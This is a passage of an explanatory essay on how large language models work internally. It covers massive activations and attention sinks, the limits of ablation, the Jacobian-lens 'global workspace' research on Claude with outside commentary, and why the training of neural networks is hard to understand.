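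An attention head's attention weights must add up to one, even when no token is useful. Many heads learn to put the surplus on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that in Llama 3 8B, removing one early MLP's contribution to the first token eliminated the sinks at every depth.

In one check that fits this picture well, Qin and colleagues multiplied the activations of the critical neurons by different factors in two models with 70 billion weights.

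| Factor | Perplexity of Llama-3.3-70B | Perplexity of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 26 | 126 |

Halving the activations did little harm, and reversing their sign did far less harm than setting them to zero. Under normalisation, a large negative entry shrinks its neighbours just as much as a large positive one. If the neurons carried instructions, reversing them should be at least as disruptive as deleting them. Qin and colleagues leave the connection with attention sinks open, so this remains an inference from the locations and the table.

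A central controller would need broad influence, which these neurons have, but it would also have to send different signals in different situations. Massive activations are nearly the same for every text. The network needs them for all texts, but they don't select how it processes a particular one. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that in six models a single entry in the input to one MLP determines whether the large values appear at all. This entry acts as a switch for those values, but it doesn't select how the network processes a particular text either.

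Ji and colleagues' results complicate the comparison. When they held the 90 key neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at their average activations, the scores were still zero, so constant activations were not enough. Their search covered both attention layers and MLPs, and at least some of the neurons it found must carry information that changes from token to token. Nobody has shown what that information is or that it directs the rest of the model.

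Models with other designs work without the large values. Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion weights from scratch, changing one design feature at a time.

| Design | Perplexity | Largest activation | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46% |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 520 | 45% |
| Bounded function instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 153 | 61% |
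| Adjustable gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 186 | 6% |

The gate lets a head reduce its own output, so the head no longer needs somewhere to put surplus attention. All four designs predict text about equally well. The standard model's dependence on massive activations therefore seems to be a side effect of its design, and the critical neurons are better described as parts the model relies on than as controllers. A useful next test would be whether the redesigned models still work after losing their most important neurons.

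### What an ablation can show

Ablation can show that a network's output depends on a component, but not that a computation happens there. Silencing three neurons destroys a model's arithmetic, grammar and general knowledge, but that is no reason to think all three abilities are located in those neurons.

A small effect is just as easy to misread. A counterweight or a change in normalisation can hide most of what a component contributes. Components can also compensate for one another's removal. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has a normal perplexity of 18, silencing any one of four critical neurons left perplexity below 19 and silencing any three left it below 25, but silencing all four raised it to nearly 1.6 million. Testing neurons one at a time would have missed them, and testing every set of four is impossible because there are about 4 × 10²² such sets in a million neurons.

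The result also depends on what replaces the missing activation. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, setting a core neuron to the value v gives a dose of

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

where a is its normal activation and m is the midpoint between its values for the true and the false statement. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for the true statement and 1 for the false one, so m is 2. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal. On the false statement the dose is +2, which doubles it. The researcher meant to remove the neuron's information but has pushed the model towards "false" both times. Replacing the activation with an average over many prompts comes closer to zero dose overall, but can still miss it badly on a particular pair.

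*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) locates the sudden appearance of massive activations in a single layer. This kind of localisation is more useful because it follows the signal itself rather than relying on damage alone. In removal experiments, comparing the effects of different removals is more informative than measuring the size of any one loss. Lu and colleagues had to silence 17 to 30 per cent of LLaVA's vision encoder before its descriptions stopped matching the pictures, and even then its sentences stayed fairly fluent. Silencing the four neurons in the language model destroyed the sentences as well. This difference is good evidence that the vision encoder supplies what the model knows about a picture, just as the domain-specific losses in Han and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of modules than a general collapse would be.

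## Do language models form a central hub?

Every transformer has one hub by design, the residual stream. Training seems to add a much narrower one within it, a small set of directions that carry the concepts a model needs for tasks such as multi-step reasoning. The evidence for this second hub is good in large language models, at least for some kinds of concept. But it does not control the network, which processes most ordinary text well enough without it.

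### Global workspace theory

The idea of looking for such a hub comes from neuroscience. Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, describes the brain as a collection of specialised processes, such as vision and movement control, that run in parallel and mostly in isolation. They share information through a workspace. It can hold very little at once, so pieces of information compete to enter it, and it broadcasts whatever gets in to all the processes. Ten processes would need 45 two-way links to reach one another directly, but only ten to connect through a shared workspace. The theory is best known as an account of consciousness, but researchers can test its claims about information flow separately.

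### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a workspace in Claude, the family of language models made by their company, Anthropic. They reasoned that a model should be able to put the contents of a workspace into words, so they searched for directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

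Their tool is the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate a matrix

J = average of ∂h′/∂h

where h is the stream at that layer and at some position in a text, and h′ is the stream at the end of the model, at the same position or a later one. Each entry of J gives the effect on one entry of h′ of a slight rise in one entry of h. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, they calculate

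lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J h))

where norm is the model's usual normalisation, W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final stream into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into shares, as a router does. The result is a ranked list of tokens.

Averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from a use specific to one text. Suppose a push in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 3 on one prompt in ten and by nothing on the rest, while a push in another direction raises it by 1 on every prompt. The averages are 0.3 and 1, so the lens links "spider" mainly to the second direction. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies W directly, but it works less well in earlier layers.

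At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has its own direction, called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of these vectors can produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as only those activations that can be made by adding positive amounts of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, a limit of one vector would reduce the plane to three rays.

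### Swapping one concept for another

The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor the answer, but the lens ranked it highly in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used for most of the experiments. To test whether the model was using this concept, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors the activation contained and swapped the two amounts. For example, amounts of 5 and 1 would become 1 and 5. They left the part of the activation at right angles to both vectors unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

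Across 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 70 per cent of trials in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the concepts typically took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answers. If the "ant" vector simply contained a little of the answer "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

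The same method changed what the model reported. When asked to think of a sport and then name it, Sonnet 4.5 answered "Soccer", but after a swap it answered "Rugby". This result is less surprising because the researchers had chosen the vectors for their effect on the model's words.

A harder test is whether other directions that represent the same concept work equally well. Gurnee and colleagues obtained a direction for each concept without using the lens, by averaging activations on prompts that involved it and subtracting an average over other concepts. They split this direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each separately.

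| | Naming an item | Answering a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the direction's variance inside the J-space | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Success when swapping J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Success when swapping the part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Success when swapping the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Success when swapping the remainder, with the J-space held at its normal values | 0% | 6% |

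Success in naming means the new item was among the model's five most probable answers, and success on the questions means the new answer ranked first. In both cases, most of the effect came from the small part inside the J-space. The last row matters most because it indicates that the rest worked mainly by changing what the J-space contained in later layers.

### Holding a concept in mind

Instructions can also change the contents of the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange" partway through. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The copied sentence was the same both times.

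Much of this effect may be priming. Just mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model that a concept was irrelevant reduced its presence but did not remove it, and forbidding the model to think about it had little effect.

An experiment with imagined properties gives better evidence of control. The researchers showed the model a piece of JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python, then did the same with other properties, such as the tense of a sentence. The imagined property became much more prominent in the J-space, usually by several standard deviations. A separate measure of the property, with its J-space component removed, stayed within about one standard deviation of normal, whereas text that really had the property moved it by three to six. The instruction therefore changed the J-space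 but left the rest of the model's representation of the text almost unchanged.

### One concept for many uses

In a workspace, one message should serve many processes. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts about France's capital, language and continent, among other things. The same swap of "France" for "China" changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. If the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, a single swap would not have changed all the answers.

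The full test used four questions for each of four categories. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 per cent, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. At normal strength it succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries, but only sometimes with months, rarely with animals and never with numbers. It tended to fail when the original concept's J-lens vector had been only weakly active. For numbers, the model may do the calculation outside the J-space or use directions that do not match those of single number tokens.

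### Tasks that bypass the J-space

Many tasks do not depend on the J-space, even when they need the same information as tasks that do. In one experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence had been inserted.

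"Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often across all these tasks, so its presence did not show that a task relied on it. He and Wu (2026) draw a similar distinction between a message that is used and one that is only forwarded. A list of tokens from the lens is therefore not a reliable record of how the model reached its answer.

In another experiment, the relevant information entered the J-space only when the task required it. A model continuing a text with short lines has to track how many characters each line contains. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not affect where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

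To see what the model could do without the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, across a band of layers. They exempted any token that the intact model was about to produce, to avoid blocking the answer. When they used the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero.

| Little affected by the widest suppression | Fell well below the level of the intact Haiku 4.5 |
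|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Two-step questions |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Trivia questions with free answers |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Summaries and translation |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Analogies and simple ciphers |
| Picking the odd one out | Writing sonnets |

The suppression also did less damage to performance on school mathematics problems when the model wrote out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replace some of what the model would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

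Gurnee and colleagues describe the division as one between flexible and automatic processing. This fits the Spanish passages well but is less helpful for the wider set of tasks. Trivia questions and multiple-choice exams both test knowledge, yet they fell on opposite sides of the division. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they cannot predict which side a new task will fall on. They also suggest defining a task as automatic if it does not need the J-space, but that makes it true by definition that automatic tasks bypass the J-space.

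### Capacity and location

Gurnee and colleagues number layers by their percentage of the model's depth, from 0 to 100. In Sonnet 4.5, the lens produced mostly noise in the first third of the layers. From about layer 38 to layer 92, it showed concepts that often persisted across tokens, and in the last few layers it mainly showed the next token.

The lens might fail in early layers, so the researchers also looked for the boundary without it. They blended the input vectors of two countries in different proportions and placed the blend in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation at that position varied smoothly with the proportions. From around layer 38, it was usually close to the activation one of the two countries would have produced, and it switched abruptly from one to the other at a certain proportion. This is good evidence of a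 real change at that depth, although the change occurred both inside and outside the J-space.

About 25 J-lens vectors were typically active at once. They never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, so most of what the network represents lies elsewhere. The number of separate ideas is probably well below 25, because several vectors can correspond to the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present across all the workspace layers together, and only one or two in any single layer.

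Lists of related words gave quite a different result. After a few animals, nearly all 80 animals on the list were present, including ones the model had not reached yet. The model seems to have been representing the category, not remembering 80 words. When the list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

### Connections to the rest of the network

A hub should also have unusually wide connections. Gurnee and colleagues measured this by feeding single directions into the next MLP and comparing the size of its output with the size for random directions. J-lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as large in the workspace layers. The directions that individual MLP neurons write to produced outputs about as large as random ones did. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports about a hundredfold difference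 in connections in some parts of the network.

A few attention heads seem to specialise in copying J-space contents between positions. The researchers ranked the heads in the workspace layers by how strongly and faithfully their weights would copy J-lens vectors, and silenced the top 1 per cent. In the most affected layers, 67 per cent of the lens's top 25 tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86 per cent when they silenced random heads from the same layers. The model's top prediction changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads.

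Silencing these copying heads had a much larger effect on a task that depended on passing a concept along. The researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it had detected. While the model read the question, they added a J-lens vector for a concept such as "lightning". The model named the planted concept in 54 per cent of trials normally and in 9 per cent with the copying heads silenced. Silencing random heads did not reduce the rate.

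These measurements partly depend on how the researchers found the vectors. Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the work and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one reply, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues point out that the lens selects directions for their effect on later outputs, so we should expect these directions to have large effects inside the network too. The wide connections are therefore weaker evidence than the experiments that split each concept in two.

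### How far the comparison with a workspace goes

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found everything that global workspace theory describes. The brain's workspace depends on recurrent connections, which let signals circulate and sustain one another. In a transformer, information passes through the layers only once for each token, so a signal cannot return to earlier layers. The researchers also found no clearly separate processors that compete to enter the J-space, and they do not know what causes a concept to enter it.

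The lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token, so "blackmail" appeared as the fragment "black". It also doesn't show how concepts relate. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, the lens lists them without indicating which belongs with which, much as the Volkswagen and the Fiat were hard to tell apart in Hinton's example.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed a neuronal version of global workspace theory, are more enthusiastic. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding a landmark because it gives their theory a mechanistic version that researchers can test. They also stress that nobody built a workspace into the model or explicitly trained it to have one. They wrote their commentary during an exchange with Anthropic's team, which added several experiments in response. Their praise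 carries weight because they know the theory well, but they are not detached observers.

They also describe differences. In their theory, the workspace consists of particular neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space consists of directions across ordinary units that also carry other information. They first thought 25 concepts was a lot for a workspace, since people can usually hold only three or four items in working memory, but the later experiments with word lists brought the figure closer to the human one. On recurrence, they suggest that successive layers may play the role of successive moments in a brain, and add that a model has a real loop whenever it generates text.

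Dehaene and Naccache proposed a further test based on experiments in which people or animals have to connect two events separated by a delay. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent. If this result holds up, it will be evidence that the J-space helps to carry information across a text.

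Butlin and colleagues separate three claims that people tend to conflate when they use the word "workspace". The weakest is that some representations are available for reporting and reasoning while others are not. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest adds that there are specialised modules that all receive the same broadcast. Butlin and colleagues consider the evidence for the weakest claim strong and the evidence for a single stream suggestive. For example, the heads that copy J-space contents scored highly on average, but each head might copy only some kinds of concept.

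That reading seems fair. The modules that Han and colleagues found were small groups of important units among many shared ones, and nobody has shown that they work in isolation and exchange results through the J-space, so they do not fill the gap. A useful test would be to swap a concept in the J-space and see whether the activity of the key units for physical and social reasoning changes together.

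### Why training might produce shared directions

The J-space is already present before a model is trained as an assistant, when it has only learned to predict text. The loss at that stage rewards correct predictions and has no term for a workspace. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, offers an explanation in his reply to Anthropic.

Nanda starts from how models recall facts. After reading "Michael Jordan", a model retrieves several facts about him, such as basketball and Chicago, before it is clear which will matter. Many later components may use "basketball", and many earlier ones may supply it, since other players' names lead to the same concept. It is efficient for all these components to represent the concept with the same direction. A concept that only one component produces and only one other reads does not need a shared direction.

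No component can set the direction for the others, so they have to converge on one through training. On any one prompt, the gradient strengthens whatever direction helps, and over many prompts most of these arbitrary changes cancel out. The direction that makes the model output "basketball" is an exception, because the model often has to output that word. Small changes towards that direction therefore accumulate, and the other components come to share it. Nanda presents this as a best guess, and nobody has yet followed the process during training.

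If the explanation is right, the shared format is a good example of order that nobody specified. It resembles the convention of driving on one side of the road, where agreement matters more than which side people choose. The usual qualification is that the gradients come from a loss measured at the output, and the output also makes the directions of words a natural choice for the format.

Nanda's team also reproduced the main findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from another developer, so the J-space is probably not unique to Claude. Nanda is less sure that the details of its structure will hold in other models, and expects the lens to miss some concepts and misidentify others.

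### Redundancy and synergy

Another way to look for a hub is to measure how components share information, without interpreting that information. Two components can carry the same information (redundancy), or together provide information that neither provides alone (synergy).

If two units both copy a third, either one determines the third unit's state. In a relation called exclusive-or, the third unit is on only when exactly one of the first two is on. If the first two are independent, knowing one of them doesn't help predict the third, but knowing both determines it.

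| Relation to the third unit | Information from the first unit | Information from the second unit | Information from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copy it | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Exclusive-or | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Silencing one of the two copies loses no information, but silencing either unit in the exclusive-or loses all of it. The exclusive-or is essentially the relation among three units that Hebbian weights could not learn, because it does not appear in any pair of units.

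Urbina-Rodríguez and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to language models in January 2026. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the study found a "synergistic core" in the middle layers, with more redundant layers before and after it. The study also linked this pattern to global workspace theory.

The J-space is also active in the middle layers, so the two findings are compatible, although they measure different things. Broadcasting a message creates redundant copies. Synergy indicates that a network is combining information from several parts, which it can do without a shared channel, as in the exclusive-or of two units. A workspace should therefore show synergy where it combines information and redundancy where it broadcasts the result. We would expect a workspace to produce high synergy in the middle layers, but high synergy alone does not identify one.

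### A hub whose messages can act as instructions

The J-space can influence what later parts of a model do, sometimes in ways that look like control. In one experiment, a model had to choose between A and B after learning whether its last choice had turned out well. Before it answered, the J-space contained words such as "repeat" or "switch". Replacing either word with the other reversed the model's choice.

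Another experiment used sentences that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, which implies France. The model had to name either that country or a different one. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the "France" vector in the early workspace layers, the model could still name France when asked to, but it wrongly named France about five times as often when asked for a different country. The later layers evidently used the concept to hold back an answer.

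Such messages meet part of the definition of a controller because they change what other components do. They also vary with the situation, unlike the massive activations behind the most fragile neurons. But a central controller would have to influence other components on most tasks, and suppressing the J-space leaves most of the model's predictions on ordinary text unchanged.

The J-space also depends on other components for its contents. When Sonnet 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42 and finally 49. Replacing 21 with 63 changed the answer to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7, and replacing 42 with 63 changed it to 70, which is 63 + 7. The model therefore used each intermediate result in the next calculation. But replacing the 4 or the 17 in the J-space had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to have happened elsewhere, with only its result entering the J-space.

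The J-space works like an office noticeboard. A note on the board can change what everyone in the office does, but someone else has to write it, and the readers decide how to respond. The J-space is therefore better described as a hub than as a controller, and it is a fairly central hub for tasks that pass intermediate results between different parts of a model. The best place to look for a controller would be the unknown mechanism that selects the J-space's contents. If a small group of attention heads turned out to make that selection across most tasks, there would be a much stronger case for calling them a controller than there is for the J-space.

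## Why is self-organised learning hard to understand?

Researchers can read every weight in an artificial neural network, save copies of it throughout training and repeat the training, but they still usually cannot explain why it produced the network it did. The difficulty therefore does not come from limited observation, as it can in studies of living brains.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, attribute part of the difficulty to three properties that training shares with complex systems in nature: it is sensitive to its starting point, contains feedback, and depends on its surroundings. They suspect that some of the difficulty is permanent. The case for that is weak. Training is hard to predict in detail, but its broad course is often very regular.

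### Kinds of opacity

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its elements that matter for knowledge. The process is essentially opaque if, given human nature, the person could never know them all. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. This idea suits neural networks because researchers understand some parts of them much better than others.

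A process can be hard to understand even when all the data about it are available. Humphreys borrows an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge printout, but nobody could tell from it how to recognise properties such as temperature or turbulence. A complete log of a network's weights has the same shortcoming.

A network can be opaque in two ways. Prediction opacity means that we don't understand why a trained network gives the outputs it does, such as why it labelled a particular X-ray as showing a tumour. Learning opacity means that we don't understand how the weights evolve during training or the phenomena that result, such as grokking and the edge of stability.

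The philosopher Florian Boge similarly distinguishes how a network learns from what it has learned, and argues that people can investigate one without the other. In one of Boge's examples, physicists removed information about a particle's mass from their data, and a network could no longer separate signals from background. The physicists had found out that the network was using this information without studying how it had learned to use it.

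Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, asks which properties of a network are enough to cause each kind of opacity. Søgaard takes a model that people easily understand, such as a short series of if-then questions, adds one property and checks whether the model becomes opaque. By this test, size is enough to cause prediction opacity, because nobody can follow a million if-then questions, however simple each one is.

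Nonlinearity alone does not explain why self-organised learning is hard to understand. A tax that starts above a certain income is nonlinear in much the same way as a common type of network unit, and taxpayers understand it. Continuous values and hidden variables without an obvious meaning do not explain the difficulty either, because small models with these properties can still be clear.

Søgaard finds that incremental training is enough to make it hard to understand how the data produced a model's weights. Suppose a model's only weight starts at 0, and each example moves it halfway towards a target. With targets of 1 and then 0, the weight goes to 0.5 and ends at 0.25. In the opposite order, it stays at 0 and then ends at 0.5. A model that stored the average of the targets would give 0.5 in either order. Even a network with two weights can therefore be hard to trace back to its data, unless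 its learning rule guarantees the same result in any order.

Boge thinks that opacity about what a model has learned is unique to deep networks. Søgaard disagrees, because other large models that learn incrementally share the relevant properties.

Søgaard's result about size applies to people who inspect a model part by part. A litre of air contains far more molecules than any network has weights, yet temperature and pressure summarise much of the air's behaviour. Søgaard therefore recommends approximating large networks with smaller ones, although this loses some accuracy. To judge Stein and Raidl's argument, we mainly need to know whether good summaries also exist for the learning process.

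### Training as a dynamical system

Stein and Raidl treat a network in training as a dynamical system, which is a set of possible states and a rule that turns each state into the next. The state is the full list of weights, and the rule is the gradient-descent update. The starting weights are the initial conditions, and the training data serve as the environment.

Each of the three properties limits what scientists can understand about natural systems. Stein and Raidl argue that the same properties cause different problems in artificial neural networks because researchers have full access to the networks.

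| Property | Main problem in nature | Main problem in networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to initial conditions | Nobody can measure the starting state exactly, so theories are hard to confirm | It is hard to foresee what a choice of starting weights will lead to |
| Feedback | Researchers rely on simulations that they cannot follow | Researchers rely on experiments and statistics instead of theory |
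| Sensitivity to surroundings | Explanations cover fewer cases | It is hard to foresee the effect of a change in the data, and explanations may cover fewer cases |

### Small differences at the start

The logistic map is a standard illustration of sensitivity to initial conditions. It is a simple model of an animal population,

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ)

where xₙ is the size of the population in generation n, on a scale from 0 to 1, and r is its growth rate. With r = 4, two populations that start at 0.51 and 0.52 soon have little in common.

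| Step | Start at 0.51 | Start at 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9996 | 0.9984 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.099 |
| 6 | 0.357 | 0.918 |
| 8 | 0.302 | 0.842 |
| 10 | 0.530 | 0.996 |

With r = 2, the same formula brings both populations to 0.5, to five decimal places, within two steps. A nonlinear rule can therefore erase small differences as well as amplify them, and one has to test which it does.

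This kind of sensitivity limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather, however good the measurements. It also makes theories hard to confirm. Normally, a better measurement of the starting state should bring a correct theory's predictions closer to what happens, but in a sensitive system it may take them further away. As a result, we can't tell from a failed prediction whether the theory or the measurement was wrong.

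Neither problem arises for a network, because researchers know the starting weights and the update rule exactly. But according to Stein and Raidl, they lack pragmatic understanding, which is the ability to tell roughly what a choice will lead to without training the network, and to design for the result they want.

Stein and Raidl's evidence that networks are sensitive comes mainly from two papers on choosing the starting weights, Glorot and Bengio (2010) and He et al. (2015). In the first, the choice changed the test error by up to 12 percentage points for one type of unit. In the second, a network learned with one choice but not with another.

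But these papers compare strategies, the probability distributions from which the starting weights are drawn, rather than two nearby starting points. A wider distribution makes all the weights larger, which is more like changing r in the logistic map than changing the starting value from 0.51 to 0.52. Stein and Raidl acknowledge that their conclusion depends on what counts as a small change.

The effect of such an initialisation strategy is also fairly easy to predict. If each unit in a layer has n inputs and outputs zero when their weighted sum is negative, random weights with variance v multiply the average squared signal by about nv/2. He initialisation uses a variance of 2/n, which keeps the signal steady. A variance of 1/n halves it at every layer, leaving about a billionth after 30 layers. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes how related calculations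 about signals in random networks led to the training of convolutional networks with 10,000 layers.

Normalisation, which most large networks now use, removes much of the remaining problem. When normalisation directly follows a layer, making all of that layer's weights ten times smaller barely changes what the next layer receives. Developers also have rules for adjusting the starting weights and learning rate to suit a network's width. So Stein and Raidl's claim that choosing a strategy is often guesswork looks out of date, at least for the failures they cite.

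A proper test of sensitivity needs two runs that differ only slightly at the start. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) did this with image classifiers in *The Butterfly Effect*. They copied a network, made a small change to one copy and trained both on the same examples in the same order, so that nothing else could make them differ. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to make the copies reach different solutions.

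They judged this by the barrier between the trained copies, which is the largest rise in loss along a straight line between the two sets of weights. For example, suppose a network multiplies an input of 1 by two weights, u and v, the target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give a loss of zero. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the output is 0 and the loss peaks at 0.5, so the barrier is 0.5.

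These two solutions compute the same function, so a barrier alone does not prove that two networks work differently. Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered the units of one copy to match the other, but this did not lower the barriers. The activations in a late layer also differed more when the barriers were higher.

The small example also suggests why timing matters. Starts of (0.01, 0.01) and (−0.01, −0.01) lead to opposite solutions, much as a small push can send a ball on the ridge of a roof down either side. Once the ball is well down one side, the same push makes no difference. In the classifiers, the same small changes had much less effect when Kwok and colleagues made them 0.5 per cent of the way through training. Halfway through, changes had to be about a tenth as large as the starting weights to produce a barrier. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*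 (2025) also reports a chaotic early phase followed by a stable one.

It is less clear whether the early phase is strictly chaotic, because chaos requires small differences to grow exponentially. Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) found it in small networks for about the first 30 passes through the data, but only with a high enough learning rate. Stein and Raidl's claim that training is sensitive to initial conditions is correct, since it does not depend on exponential growth. The newer experiments support this claim better than the evidence Stein and Raidl cite, but also show that most of the sensitivity comes very early.

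### Feedback and training data

Stein and Raidl mean feedback between the weights and the gradient, since every change in a weight alters the gradient for the next step. Their example from nature is predators and prey, where each successful hunt changes the size of the populations and so affects later hunts. Equations for the individual animals often have no usable solution, so researchers simulate the animals and then have to make sense of a simulation too long for anyone to follow.

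Researchers do not need a separate simulation to study a network, because running the training program reproduces the learning process itself. But without a theory of how the weights change, they have to generalise from repeated experiments. Stein and Raidl cite a critique by Herrmann and colleagues, who argue that researchers often design experiments that favour the result they hope for, concentrate on performance and leave important concepts vague. They add that researchers overstate the reliability of statistical tests, and that some published results have not held up when others repeated the work.

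A theory can still be possible when there is feedback. Gradient descent on the bowl-shaped loss ½cx² involves the same feedback, but after n steps the weight x is (1 − ηc)ⁿ times its starting value. Stein and Raidl also note that ecologists can describe the two populations mathematically without describing every animal. In realistic networks, the main obstacle is probably the combination of feedback, nonlinearity and a very large number of interacting weights.

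An explanation of a self-organised system may hold only in certain surroundings, because the system responds to them. Some ants forage throughout the day in mild weather but take a long break at midday when it is hot, so an explanation of their behaviour on mild days may fail on hot ones. For a network, the surroundings are the training data and their order. A network must be sensitive to its data to learn, but the effects of this sensitivity can be hard to foresee. In an experiment by Koh and Liang, an invisible change to one training image changed the trained network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. The change was a deliberate attack, so the result is better evidence that such effects are possible than that they are common.

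The order of the data can matter too. Bengio and colleagues trained a classifier on simple shapes, such as squares and circles, and then on more varied rectangles and ellipses. Its accuracy on new shapes depended on when they switched.

Ordinary reshuffling seems to have milder effects. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracked which kinds of text contributed most at each stage of training, in models with 160 million and 410 million weights. The pattern stayed broadly the same when the starting weights or the order of the data changed, although the order may matter somewhat more than the starting weights. One run that went badly wrong had a clearly different pattern.

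Stein and Raidl leave open whether sensitivity to data prevents general explanations of training. They know of no study that has tested whether such an explanation still holds when the data change. Research on the loss partly answers the question.

### Regularity across training runs

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared fifty training runs of language models to find out how much chance affects the outcome. Each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, had ten runs, each with different starting weights and a different order of data. For a given size, accuracy was consistent across runs, except for two of the largest models, whose loss had spiked during training. Models of all sizes also went through similar phases of learning at similar times.

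The runs agreed less on individual answers. Cohen's κ, which is 1 when two models always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance, peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. If two models both choose each of four options equally often, they agree by chance on 25 per cent of questions, so a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5 per cent.

Separate training runs may produce more similar predictions when the model is larger. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of separate runs first converge sharply, then diverge, and finally converge again slowly. This last convergence was faster in larger models and never happened in the smaller ones.

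The amount of variation between runs also depends on the test. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that three runs of a model with 3 billion weights averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of general tasks, but their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points.

The loss is more regular still. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how far it will fall as models, data and computing power grow. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, showed that the whole course of training can be predictable, not just its end. They trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million weights on images and on records of chess games. Each model received roughly the amount of data that makes the best use of the available computing power. They then rescaled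 each loss curve:

ℓ(x) = (loss after a fraction x of training − L₀) / (final loss − L₀)

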